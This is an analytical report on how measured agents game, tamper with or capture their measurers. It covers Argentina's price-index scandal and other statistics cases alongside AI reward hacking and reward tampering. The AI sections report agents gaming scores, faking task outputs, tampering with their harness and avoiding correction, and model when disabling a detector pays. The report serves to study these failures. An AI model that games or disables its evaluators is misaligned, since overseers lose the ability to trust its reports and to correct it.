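# How optimizing agents capture the institutions that measure their performance

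## What it means to corrupt a measure of one's own performance

People often use numbers to decide whom to trust, pay or re-elect. Lenders look at a government's deficit, voters at the inflation rate, school boards at exam results, and AI developers at their systems' test scores. Those being measured often have some influence over how the number is produced, and they may use it. Economists, political scientists and official statisticians have long studied how this happens and what prevents it. AI researchers have more recently arrived at the same problem from a different direction.

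Three roles recur throughout this report. The *agent* is the party whose performance is measured and who can affect the measure. The *principal* relies on the measure to reward, punish or trust the agent. The *measurer* is the office, auditor, sensor or scoring program that produces the measure. If a teacher's pay depends on her pupils' marks in a yearly test, she is the agent, the school board that pays her is the principal, and the examiner who sets and marks the test is the measurer. She can raise the marks honestly by teaching better. She can also raise them without improving the pupils' knowledge of the subject, either by drilling them in the examiner's favourite question formats or by opening the packet of answer sheets and correcting some of the answers before it goes to the examiner.

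A teacher who drills students on predictable exam questions is *gaming* the measure. Scores rise without the learning they stand for, although the exam works as designed. A teacher who opens the packet of answers and rewrites them is *tampering*, which means changing the measurer, its inputs or its output so that the measure no longer reflects what happened. Less predictable questions defeat the drill but don't prevent tampering. For that, the exam board needs a lock or a second examiner whom the teacher cannot reach. If the teacher gains a say in who the examiner is and what the examiner earns, that is *capture*, a lasting influence over the measurer, and she no longer needs to open packets every year. *Independence* in appointment, dismissal, funding, method and publication protects the measurer against all this.

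### From raw data to headline figure

A national government is an odd agent because it usually owns the institution that measures its performance. It wants to show high growth, low inflation and a small deficit, and Aragão and Linsi (2022) observe in *Many shades of wrong* that only the state apparatus under its control has the data to calculate these figures.

*The manipulation of official statistics as corruption and ways of understanding it* divides the life of an official statistic into eight stages. For a consumer price index, the usual measure of inflation, experts first agree on a standard method for choosing which goods to count and how to weight them. Someone then decides to produce the index and finds the money. The statistical office prepares the work by choosing its sources and its sample of shops. Collectors note the prices, clerks clean the data, and statisticians combine many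 thousands of prices into one figure. The office then releases the figure, and the public decides whether to believe it.

A government with a stake in the result can interfere at every one of these stages. It can lobby for a flattering standard before data collection begins. The European Union's definition of government debt, for example, leaves out unpaid bills to suppliers. Statisticians wanted to change this in 2013, but according to a press account the treasuries of the member states refused. A government can also underfund an inconvenient survey, or push the statistics office towards a data source that suits it. It can alter entries or the total. In the 1970s the ruler of the Central African Republic reportedly had about a million people added to a census that had found some two million. A government can also interfere with the release of numbers without changing them. In 2005, according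 to press reports, political supervisors in the US Justice Department told the head of its statistics bureau to cut from a news release the finding that police treated black and Hispanic drivers more aggressively in traffic stops. He refused. The department put the report online without a news release, where journalists could not find it, and he lost his post. If nothing else works, a government can attack the statisticians in public until people stop believing any figures.

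The sequence can also run backwards. Officials start from the growth rate they want, do a trial calculation, and then go back and change whatever inputs prevent that result. A false headline figure therefore tends to have false components beneath it, which matters to anyone trying to detect one. Honest statisticians can also publish a false figure if a ministry doctors the records it sends them, even when their calculations are correct. Their only defence may be to refuse the source and publish nothing.

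### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about measures under pressure is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's original version was narrower and came out of forecasting that went wrong.

Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the Bank of England, which he joined in 1968, asked him whether the public's demand for money followed predictably from incomes and interest rates. His 1970 estimates suggested that it did. The Bank used them as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, since with a stable demand for money it could steer by interest rates alone. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down. Banks were now free to compete, and they offered such high rates on large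 deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money again. The broad measure of money grew far more than incomes and interest rates implied, while a narrower measure remained predictable. Much the same happened in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, almost always to whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. For a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975, Goodhart wrote what he calls a "jocular footnote" saying that a statistical pattern tends to break down as soon as a government relies on it to steer the economy. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that such a pattern may be genuine and yet depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

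Nobody falsified anything and the statisticians counted the deposits correctly, but the deposits no longer meant what they used to. Goodhart's law, as first stated, therefore covers gaming at most, and an incorruptible measurer does not protect against gaming. The American psychologist Donald Campbell came closer to describing tampering when he held that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures".

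*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that the popular slogan does not distinguish. Let *G* be the goal and *M* the measure. In the *regressional* case, *M* is *G* plus random noise, so selecting the highest values of *M* also selects for lucky noise, and *G* tends to be lower than *M*. (If goal and noise both follow a bell curve around zero with the same spread, the expected *G* is half of *M*.) This happens whenever the measure is inexact, even if no agent is trying to game it. In the *extremal* case, selection pushes *M* into a range where its earlier relationship to *G* fails, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers planned for. In the *causal* case, the principal's intervention breaks the link between *M* and *G*. The *adversarial* case requires another agent with its own goals, and it is the one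 that matters here. That agent may manipulate a neglected cause of *M*, like the people in colonial India who are said to have bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. Or the agent may set *M* directly, as the teacher does with her pupils' answers, after which *M* carries no information about *G*.

### Four ways to bend a statistic

Officials manipulate statistics in more ways than having a minister dictate a number. Aragão and Linsi studied three scandals, including those over Argentina's price index between 2007 and 2015 and Greece's deficit figures in the 2000s, and distinguished four types of manipulation. The following examples of each type are set in an invented country with an election due in spring.

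Outright manipulation occurs when the people in charge know a roughly correct figure but publish one that no legitimate method would produce. For example, a labour survey puts unemployment at 9.4 percent, but the minister's office orders the statisticians to publish 7.9 percent, and they comply.

One way to corrupt a measure is to fill gaps in the data with convenient guesses. Suppose nobody has surveyed a country's small farms for twelve years, and the statistician responsible thinks output grew by between 1 and 5 percent. The ministry would like 5, so he writes 5. He may not feel that he is lying, because he does not know the true figure.

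The international manual allows more than one way to count the housing costs of people who own their homes. The office has always used a method that now gives inflation of 4.6 percent. The government urges it to switch to a more favourable one, which gives 3.1 percent. Both figures are defensible, and switching would break no rule.

A government can lower its measured deficit by rearranging the underlying transactions, even when statisticians record every payment correctly. If a country counts its deficit by cash paid out, and its treasury pays road builders the two billion it owes them in January instead of December, the deficit for the earlier year is two billion lower. Before the launch of the euro, the French government took over France Télécom's pension obligations in return for a single payment of 37.5 billion francs. Accounting rules let it book the payment at once and the pensions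 later, which helped bring the deficit just under the limit of 3 percent of national income.

Ordering a false figure and pressing a statistician to skew his guess are both clearly tampering. Delaying a payment is gaming, because the measurer still does its job throughout. Changing the method is a borderline case, but it counts as tampering here because the government changes how the measurer works in order to change the result, even if no single step looks improper.

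Outright manipulation requires a statistical office with hardly any independence, and guessing requires one that lacks the means to measure. If the office is competent but not well protected, it is easier to manipulate the method. If the office is both competent and independent, a government can only rearrange the payments, which it can do without a statistician's consent. A stronger office therefore seems to partly change the form of manipulation instead of ending it, though it also leaves less room for manipulation.

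Aragão and Linsi found that outright manipulation was rare in their three cases. They looked only at governments that got caught, so their work doesn't show how common manipulation of any kind is. But outright manipulation is presumably the easiest kind to catch, so its rarity even among these governments is a little more telling.

### When nobody knows the true number

Even when a figure has been falsified, there is often no single true figure to compare it with. International manuals offer a choice of methods because economies differ, and the choice can greatly change the result. Accepted methods valued foreign investors' stakes in unlisted Danish companies at anywhere from 22 to 156 percent of Denmark's national income, though Aragão and Linsi acknowledge that this example is extreme. A more ordinary example is Brazil's public debt in 2012, which was 58.7 percent of national income by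 the central bank's method and 68 percent by the International Monetary Fund's. Figures also contain errors. A country's accounts with the rest of the world draw on customs, ports, banks, tax offices and embassies, and even two well-run countries will disagree about the goods they ship to each other. In parts of West Africa, the researcher Morten Jerven found governments that did not know the size of their own populations.

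Every figure is somewhat wrong, so error alone does not show manipulation. Aragão and Linsi borrow a test from Kenneth Prewitt, a former director of the US Census Bureau, who defines interference as shaping a statistic for partisan advantage against the judgment of a non-partisan statistical agency. By this test, even a defensible number can be manipulated if the statisticians would otherwise have published a different one. The test is hard to apply because outsiders seldom see what the statisticians would have published. It also assumes that the agency has its own judgment. Once a government has filled the agency with loyalists, there may be no independent judgment left to overrule, in which case capture hides the evidence of interference.

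*The manipulation of official statistics as corruption and ways of understanding it* takes a harder line and treats all such conduct as corruption, including the choice of convenient methods and the defence of biased standards. It excludes honest mistakes and lack of skill because they are not intentional. Intent is hard to prove, but the paper adds that an innocent error becomes manipulation when officials resist correcting it, especially if the error suits them. Outsiders can sometimes check for such resistance. They can also look at the order of events, since an office that fixes and publishes its method before the data arrive cannot have picked the method for its result. Aragão and Linsi would reply that whoever decides which departures are scandalous has interests too. They are right, but this is a reason to look closely at the accusers and hardly a reason to give up the distinction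 between manipulation and honest error.

### Reward, reward hacking and reward tampering

The agent can also be an AI model. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model by trial and error. The model takes actions and receives a number, the *reward*, that depends on how they turn out, and training then makes high-reward behaviour more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses some for breaking it. Here the principal is the developer, and the measurer is whatever computes the reward, which may be a program, a second model or a person watching.

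*Reward hacking* means that a model earns a high score by a route its designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it through the gap between the true objective and the proxy that training rewards instead, which is *G* minus *M* in the notation above. Hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards outputs that raise *M* while *G* declines. In the classic case, the developers used a boat-racing game's own points as the reward. The model found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, on fire and colliding with other boats. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players but never finished the race. This was gaming, since the points counter worked exactly as programmed.

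*Reward tampering* is the narrower term, for cases where the model alters the process that computes or feeds its score. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives the example of modifying the code that calculates the reward. Usage is not settled, and Wang and colleagues list reward tampering as a near-synonym of reward hacking. The narrower sense is worth keeping because, as with the teacher, a better-designed reward may prevent gaming but does little against an agent that can rewrite the calculation.

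Some cases are hard to classify as either gaming or tampering. In one experiment, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which clip came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. It changed no code, and the judges followed their instructions. Whether the hand gamed the judges or tampered with their input depends on whether the camera's view counts as part of the measurer. The developers addressed the problem by adding visual depth cues.

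*Tmax* (2026), a report on training models to work through a computer's command line, describes a case closer to the invented statistic. One model had to extract invoice figures from a set of documents. It accidentally deleted the documents, made placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the table of figures by hand. It remarked in its reasoning that the evaluation probably checked only the final state of the files. The attempt scored zero, and a light check of the runs turned up only one other clear case.

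Tampering, as defined above, concerns what happened to the measurement, whatever went on inside the agent, so the dispute about intent matters less here. Dharna and colleagues stress that the models in many such episodes had no knowledge that anyone disapproved and were maximizing the feedback they got. Tampering can also persist. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines systems that rewrite their own harness, the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools. Each round inherits the changes of the round before, so a corrupted check can stay in place and later corruption can build on it, which is perhaps the closest a machine comes to capture.

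### The model and the company

In AI, both the model and the company that builds it are agents. The company is also the model's principal, while acting as an agent for the regulators, customers and investors who rely on what it reports about safety. A company that chooses its own safety tests, runs them and decides which results to publish has much the same relationship to those tests as a government has to its statistical office. At least in principle, it could use all four types of manipulation. It could publish a failure rate that its staff know to be false, or report a figure at the low end of the guesses for a risk that nobody has measured. It could pick whichever of several defensible test settings gives the best result. Or it could train the model on the kinds of question it expects in the test and leave the rest of the model's behaviour alone.

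The interests of a model and its developer sometimes conflict and sometimes coincide. A model that fakes its results during training costs its developer money, so the developer has a strong reason to look for the deception. When a model cheats on a public benchmark, the inflated score also makes the developer look better, so the developer has less reason to investigate. A safeguard against one of them may therefore do nothing about the other. For example, a regulator who sees only the developer's summary still has to rely on the developer, however thoroughly it monitors its model.

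## Theory: when corrupting the measurer pays

An agent that can influence its measurer does not always try to corrupt it. Economists have studied when corruption is worthwhile for the agent since the 1980s. They mostly had workers and inspectors in mind, but their answers also apply to governments and, with more reservations, to AI models. In the economists' models, raising rewards or penalties can also raise what an agent gains by controlling whoever checks its performance, which is a problem for anyone who sets them.

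### Strong rewards and unmeasured work

Economists used to model the agent as having a single task. Tying his pay to results made him work harder but also exposed him to bad luck, and the best contract balanced the two. These models could not easily explain why so many employers pay a flat wage. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explained flat wages by modeling an agent with several tasks.

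One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In the model, a teacher divides her effort between the tested skills and everything else, and the school pays a fixed salary plus a commission on test results. Suppose a little more effort on the tested skills is worth *B*₁ per hour to the school, effort on the rest is worth *B*₂ per hour, and each extra hour on the tested skills makes the teacher drop *d* hours of the rest. If the test measures the basic skills perfectly, the best commission is

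*B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂.

When both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and neither displaces the other, the best commission is 1, so the teacher receives the full value of the extra work. If each hour of one displaces half an hour of the other, the best commission falls to 0.5, and if it displaces a full hour, it falls to zero. Random error in the test moves the best commission closer to zero because it makes the teacher's pay risky.

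A more accurate test therefore does not fix the scheme, because the problem is the work that the test leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can easily measure whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, and a job done without any care is worth nothing to her. Any bonus for speed would lead the builder to focus only on speed, so the best contract pays a flat fee, even if the builder does not mind risk. This result holds only if the builder will willingly do some work for a flat fee and divide it as the homeowner asks, since otherwise the fee buys nothing.

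Fast-food chains fit the theory. Franchisees kept their stores' profits after paying royalties of at most 10 percent of sales to the chain, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that an employed manager with a large commission would chase this year's sales and let the store's long-term value decline. Other explanations are possible, so the pattern is only a weak test of the theory.

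Although a school board can switch to a flat salary, voters and lenders cannot agree among themselves to stop reacting to inflation and deficits. A government's reward for good figures therefore stays strong even when, according to the theory, it should be weaker.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also touch on cheating, with the example of a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, whom the authorities caught in 1989 giving her geography classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. In a footnote they add that if an agent can spend resources manipulating a measure, the principal should weigh that waste against the honest work the incentive brings. Their remedy is again to reward the measure more cautiously. But their model takes the measure as given, with some error, and includes no examiner whom the agent could bribe or dismiss.

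### The price of an honest supervisor

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the French economist Jean Tirole added a supervisor to the model of a principal and an agent. The agent works under either easy or hard conditions and knows which, while the principal sees only the output. When conditions are easy, the agent can pretend they are hard, work less, and still collect good pay. His gain from doing this is Δ. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of the true conditions, which she can hide but not forge, and sometimes finds nothing.

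When she holds proof that conditions were easy, her report would cost the agent Δ. He would pay up to that amount for her silence, and Tirole assumes that the two would keep such a bargain even though no court would enforce it. The principal can prevent the bargain by paying the supervisor a reward *s* for handing over the proof, provided that

*s* ≥ Δ.

Later versions of the model assume that bribes lose value in the transfer, because the parties must disguise them as favours or because they might get caught. If the supervisor gets only a fraction *f* of each bribe's value, the condition becomes *s* ≥ *f*Δ. With Δ at 10 and *f* at 0.6, for example, a reward of 6 is enough to keep her honest.

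In this model the principal does no worse by preventing bribery than by allowing it, since he can always pay the supervisor what the agent would have paid. But keeping the supervisor honest costs money, because the supervisor has to earn more for an unfavourable report than for finding nothing, and the required reward grows with the agent's stake. So the principal may prefer to shrink the stake by making the agent's pay depend less on results. Tirole also arrives at weak incentives, though for a different reason from Holmstrom and Milgrom's.

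The two theories conflict over how to pay the measurer. Tirole's reward for damaging findings is a strong incentive on one part of the supervisor's job. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning implies that it would pull her away from the other parts, such as looking for evidence that clears the agent. If she could forge evidence, she could also use it to extort money from the agent, but Tirole assumes she can't forge it. A statistician who fills gaps with estimates has much more freedom, so Tirole's reward seems better suited to tax inspection than to national accounts.

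There is also the matter of who pays. In Tirole's model the principal sets the supervisor's pay. The lenders who rely on a country's deficit figure don't pay the country's statisticians, and the government, which does, can punish them as well as bribe them. Tirole's condition extends easily to this case. Let *L* be what an unfavourable report would cost the supervisor, such as her post, and let *c* be what a false report would cost her in conscience, reputation or risk of prosecution. She reports honestly if

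*s* + *c* ≥ *f*Δ + *L*.

If the principal cannot pay her, *s* is zero and only the other terms matter. A law against dismissing her reduces *L*. An outside audit raises *c* because it makes a false report more likely to be discovered.

An agent may bribe the supervisor before she has found anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extended Tirole's model to include bribes to stop monitoring. It found that the principal can ignore this kind of bribe if monitoring is likely to produce information with little effort. Presumably a supervisor who expects to find evidence easily, and to be rewarded for it, would demand a larger bribe than one whose work is laborious and seldom turns anything up.

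### What a disabled detector is worth

The following example is an illustration made for this text, with invented numbers. An agent puts in honest effort *e* and manipulation *m*, and the measure reports the sum, *e* + *m*. He earns *w* for each reported unit. Effort costs him *e*²/2 and manipulation costs him *km*²/2, so a larger *k* means that the figures are harder to fake. A detector catches some of the manipulation. The penalty he expects is *xm*, where *x* combines the chance of detection with the size of the fine. His payoff is

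*w*(*e* + *m*) − *e*²/2 − *km*²/2 − *xm*.

One more unit of effort earns him *w* and costs him *e*, so he stops at *e* = *w*. One more unit of manipulation earns *w* − *x* after the expected penalty and costs *km*, so he stops at *m* = (*w* − *x*)/*k*. If the expected penalty *x* is at least as large as the reward *w*, he doesn't manipulate.

At this best level, manipulation adds (*w* − *x*)²/(2*k*) to his payoff. If he could switch the detector off, *x* would drop to zero and manipulation would add *w*²/(2*k*). The difference between the two is the most he would pay to disable the detector:

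*x*(2*w* − *x*)/(2*k*).

With *k* = 2, the numbers come out as follows.

| Reward *w* | Penalty *x* | Manipulation *m* | Gain from it, detector on | Gain from it, detector off | Value of disabling the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.2475 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Raising the penalty from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts manipulation by three quarters if the detector stays in place, but it also gives the agent more reason to disable the detector. Suppose he must give up 0.23 of his payoff to disable it. At the lower penalty, he leaves it alone and inflates his figure by 0.2. At the higher penalty, he disables it and inflates his figure by 0.5, so raising the penalty more than doubles the manipulation.

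Higher stakes have a similar effect. Doubling the reward from 1 to 2 raises the value of disabling the detector from 0.21 to 0.51. Cutting the reward back to 1 would lower that value, but it would also halve honest effort, since *e* = *w*.

The principal can escape this by protecting the detector. Once the penalty reaches the reward, *w*, the value to the agent of disabling the detector levels off at *w*²/(2*k*), which is 0.25 when the reward is 1. If disabling it costs the agent more than that, the principal can set any penalty he likes. But this maximum rises with the square of the reward, so when the reward is 2, disabling the detector has to cost the agent more than 1, four times as much.

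These figures are for a single round. In the first case, an agent who installs a loyal inspector for ten rounds gains up to 2.1 instead of 0.21, ignoring any discount for delay. Capture can therefore be worthwhile even when a bribe for a single round would not be.

The example assumes the principal doesn't notice that the detector is off. In the first case the reported figure would jump from 1.2 to 1.5, and a principal with a rival measure might wonder why. If lenders believe that a country has captured its statistical office, they will discount its figures, and the reward for inflating them will fall. The agent gains most from capture when the principal is unaware of it or has no other source of data.

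### From gaming to degrading the evaluator

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI. The AI model being trained divides limited effort among many qualities of its work, such as accuracy and brevity, and the evaluation scores only some of them. The AI model gives weight λ to the evaluation and 1 − λ to the principal's true priorities, so an unscored quality counts for only 1 − λ of its true worth. If λ is 0.5 and the evaluation gives pleasing the user twice its proper weight, the AI model acts as if pleasing the user were worth 1.5 times its true value and every unscored quality were worth half its true value. Wang and Huang identify the excess weight on pleasing the user with *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear.

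They expect the problem to grow as models get more tools, because tools can fail alone or in combination. If every pair interacts, ten tools require at least 55 checks and twenty require at least 210. An evaluation budget that grows only in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of these checks.

Wang and Huang argue that this distortion is inevitable because any score holds less information than the work it summarizes, and they regard a single overall score as the worst case. But a single score can hold little information and still give the model nothing to exploit, if it weighs every quality exactly as the principal does. The theorem depends instead on the evaluation ignoring some qualities altogether. Most real evaluations surely do, but not every evaluation has to.

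Wang and Huang conjecture that past some threshold of capability, a model starts to spend effort on weakening the evaluation. It would do this by producing work too complex for the evaluator to assess, without changing the evaluator's code. Strictly speaking, this is still gaming, but it deprives the principal of the measure much as tampering would. The shift would happen because honest work has diminishing returns, so past the threshold the model gains more by putting an extra unit of effort into weakening the evaluation. Over some range of capability, a more capable model could then leave its principal worse off.

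Wang and Huang say that they have not proved this and that the result depends on how fast the returns to each activity fall. The worked example suggests the same result if a more capable agent finds faking easier. Halving *k* from 2 to 1 doubles the value of disabling the detector in every row of the table.

### Causal diagrams of reward tampering

The economic models take the agent's goals as given and change the payoffs, but the designer of a machine can also choose what it optimizes. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) describes this choice as the one key advantage people would have over a machine more intelligent than themselves. The fuller analysis that replaced that report, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), examines which designs would give a model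 no reason to tamper with its reward, however capable it became.

They draw the situation as a diagram with squares for the model's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow from one item to another means that the first can affect the second. A model has a reason to influence something only if it can do so and doing so raises its reward, so a chain of arrows must run from a decision through that thing to a reward. A diagram without such a chain rules out the incentive, but a diagram with one shows only that the incentive is possible, because it also depends on the details.

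In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model's action can affect its reward in two ways. It can change the state of the world, as the designer intends, or it can change the *reward function*, the program that turns the state of the world into a score. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a model pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. If the model visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. The model can also step on two other squares that switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between minus one and plus one. An ordinary model that plays perfectly sets both rewards to plus one and then collects all the rocks and diamonds.

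One remedy is for the model to evaluate all its future plans with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function. A minister who judged every future budget by today's deficit rules would likewise gain nothing by changing them, but he might still want to stop his successors from doing so. The model can have the same incentive. If it takes into account that a later reward function will steer its later actions, it avoids the user, who could correct the function, and keeps gathering rocks. Evading correction still counts as tampering under the paper's definition, even though the model no longer rewrites the function. If the model instead plans as though its current function will guide all its later actions, it has no incentive to seek or avoid correction, and in the grid world it gathers diamonds as intended. However, it also has no incentive to protect its reward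 function from accidents.

Another remedy treats the user's corrections as evidence about what the user wants. The model then tries to satisfy the user's real wishes, which it cannot alter, and falsified evidence would only mislead it. The designer has to specify in advance how the user's behaviour relates to those wishes, because the model never observes the wishes and so cannot learn the relationship from data. If the specification is wrong, the model may treat a valid correction as uninformative. In a variant, the model estimates what reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless course of action. Both versions leave the model with a reason to gather more information, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it might do so by forcefully interrogating the user.

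None of this protects the reward function's inputs. In a second grid world, the reward depends on what the model's camera shows, and the model can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. Everitt and colleagues suggest computing the reward from the model's internal estimate of where the diamonds are. That estimate can account for the pictures being fake, because the model put them there itself. This works only if the reward function reads the estimate correctly. Otherwise, the model could score well by entering internal states that the function misreads.

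The designs also require that the reward function affect the world only through the model's actions. If others can inspect the function, the model might change it to persuade them that the model will cooperate. The analysis covers only one fixed task, learned while the model is in use, and leaves open how to write a good reward function. The paper offers principles rather than tested training methods.

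Designers of human institutions cannot rewrite a finance minister's goals in this way, but they can change the payoffs, as in the worked example, or cut the arrow from the minister's decisions to the measurer, as an independence law tries to do. Everitt and colleagues doubt that cutting the arrow would be enough for AI, because a sufficiently capable model might get around most barriers.

### Whether trained models pursue reward

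The causal analysis also assumes that a model optimizes the objective its designers gave it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an incentive changes nothing unless it enters the agent's decision, however anyone describes the incentive. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that incentives often don't enter the decisions of trained models.

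Turner argues that, during training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at those moments concern rubbish and bins, so the training strengthens those. Later the robot learns that the button produces reward. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training so far has given it that goal. A robot whose goal is tidying might even avoid the button, since pressing it would turn the robot into one that no longer tidies. Some textbook proofs show that learning ends in maximum reward, but Turner replies that they depend on trying actions that no real system could risk.

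Defenders of the economic approach can answer that the agent need not literally want anything, since Wang and Huang require only that a model behave as if it were maximizing something. This defence is reasonable when the model faces situations like those in its training. It is much weaker for predicting what a model would do the first time it had a chance to disable its evaluator, which is what the worked example is supposed to help with.

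Turner's argument also has a gap, because a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins and so may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that several quite different motivations, including the pursuit of reward, would do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no indirect reasoning, though the same is true of some closely related goals.

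Good behaviour in training cannot show whether a model aims to do the task or to get a high score, because both kinds of model act alike whenever doing the task well earns a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that versions of one OpenAI model without safety training often sided with what they believed the grader rewarded. It would therefore be unwise to assume either that trained models pursue reward or that they don't.

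### Governments are not single agents

A government doesn't optimize a single payoff either. The minister who gains from a low inflation figure may leave office in two years, while successors bear the loss of trust. Capture can therefore benefit the person who can arrange it even if it leaves the country as a whole worse off. The *w* and *x* in the worked example thus belong to particular people, not to the government as a whole.

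A false figure also usually needs the cooperation of several officials. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a minister gains 10 from a false figure, and that eight officials would have to keep quiet, each expecting to lose 2 by taking part. Compensating them would cost 16, more than the minister gains. But if the minister can make each of them lose 3 for refusing, all eight are better off complying, and the minister pays nothing. Threats can therefore work where bribes would be too expensive, and in such a case protecting officials from dismissal could do more to prevent false figures than raising their pay. Some officials refuse anyway, as the head of the US justice statistics bureau did in 2005, when he lost his post for it.

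The principal may also be divided, though all these models assume that it wants the truth. A bank that already holds a country's bonds may prefer a flattering deficit figure, at least until it has sold them, while a bank deciding whether to buy wants an accurate one. If the creditors who prefer flattering figures have more say over how closely anyone checks them, the detector may stay unprotected even though other principals would pay to protect it.

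## Argentina's price index, 2007 to 2015

Until 2007 Argentina's National Institute of Statistics and Censuses (INDEC) was one of the best statistical agencies in Latin America, according to the Wilson Center's *Lies, damn lies*. Its consumer price index for Greater Buenos Aires served as the national inflation figure. In 2006 Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade under President Néstor Kirchner, began pressuring INDEC's staff over the index. They resisted for most of a year, until the government replaced them. Moreno kept his post until 2013, under Kirchner's wife and successor, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner.

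### What a low figure was worth

Argentina had a presidential election in 2007, and inflation had begun to worry voters. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the price index at the time, considers the election the government's main motive for interfering with it. The government also had a financial motive, because some of its debt grew with the index. After defaulting in 2001, it had offered creditors peso bonds that were adjusted daily to the index, and Aragão and Linsi put such bonds at 39 percent of the public debt by 2007.

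Suppose the state owes 100 pesos of inflation-indexed principal, due in three years, and prices actually rise by 25 percent a year. The principal should grow to 100 × 1.25³, or about 195 pesos. If the official index shows only 10 percent a year, it grows to 100 × 1.1³, or about 133. The state saves 62 pesos, and the lender's 133 pesos buy only what 68 pesos bought at the start. The saving grows with true inflation, so the state had the most to gain from controlling INDEC when prices were rising fastest.

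Miguel Kiguel, a former finance secretary, estimated in GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA* (early 2011) that the intervention had cut the country's debt by $22 billion and its interest payments by $800 million. According to Bevacqua, one official had justified the intervention as a way to short-change international bondholders. But by 2011 Argentina's state pension system held most of the debt, so Argentines were bearing much of the loss.

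### The year the statisticians held out

In May 2006 Moreno asked to meet INDEC's technicians, saying that he wanted to understand how they measured inflation. He pressed Bevacqua for the exact items her collectors priced and the addresses of the shops they visited. Aragão and Linsi presume that he meant to pressure the shopkeepers. That would have been gaming, since INDEC would still have correctly recorded real prices, but only in shops that Moreno had already visited. Bevacqua's team refused, and could cite Argentina's 1968 statistics law, which makes data about individual shops and households secret.

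Moreno then sent his own people to monitor the production of the index. He questioned individual prices, suggested changes and called the existing method "unpatriotic". Bevacqua recalls that the demands and threats became daily. Her staff again refused to cooperate.

The index would also have been hard to falsify from outside. Collectors and clerks cross-checked every entry on a secure computer system, so anyone trying to change the prices had to coerce many people at once. The calculation used so many prices that, in Bevacqua's view, altering a few could not reliably produce a chosen headline figure.

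In January 2007 the government went from trying to persuade INDEC's statisticians to removing them. INDEC compiled a weekly preview of each month's index, and the preview for January was high. *Alegato Causa N° 5197/2007 Manipulación de datos en el INDEC* (Luciani and Ipohorski Lenkiewicz, 2024), the outline of the prosecutors' closing argument against Moreno, lists the readings. The preview showed a monthly rise of 1.5 percent in the first week and 2.1 percent in the second and third. Then Beatriz Paglieri, a government loyalist, came into the office, and the third week's reading dropped to 1.5 percent. By the fourth week the reading was 1.1 percent, and Bevacqua and another senior statistician, Clyde Charré de Trabucchi, had lost their posts.

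Aragão and Linsi add that the prices of lettuce and prepaid phone cards had moved unexpectedly that month, which raised a real question of method and gave the government an opportunity to act. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bevacqua left on 29 January because she had refused to supply information about the shops. President Kirchner replaced her with Paglieri by decree. INDEC published the January index a week after Bevacqua left. The prosecutors' list of people removed from their posts also includes INDEC's director and his deputy, several price analysts, and Cynthia Pok, who ran the household survey.

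### Removing the prices that rose most

The new managers began with small changes. They switched to a type of health insurance whose price had moved less, took hotel prices from the government's tourism secretariat instead of asking hotels, and left out some foods whose prices had changed "abnormally". This lowered the index a little, but not enough. They then began to replace every price that had risen by more than 15 percent, mostly with prices that Moreno's department had agreed with producers and distributors. The prosecutors described caps and patches in INDEC's software that did part of this.

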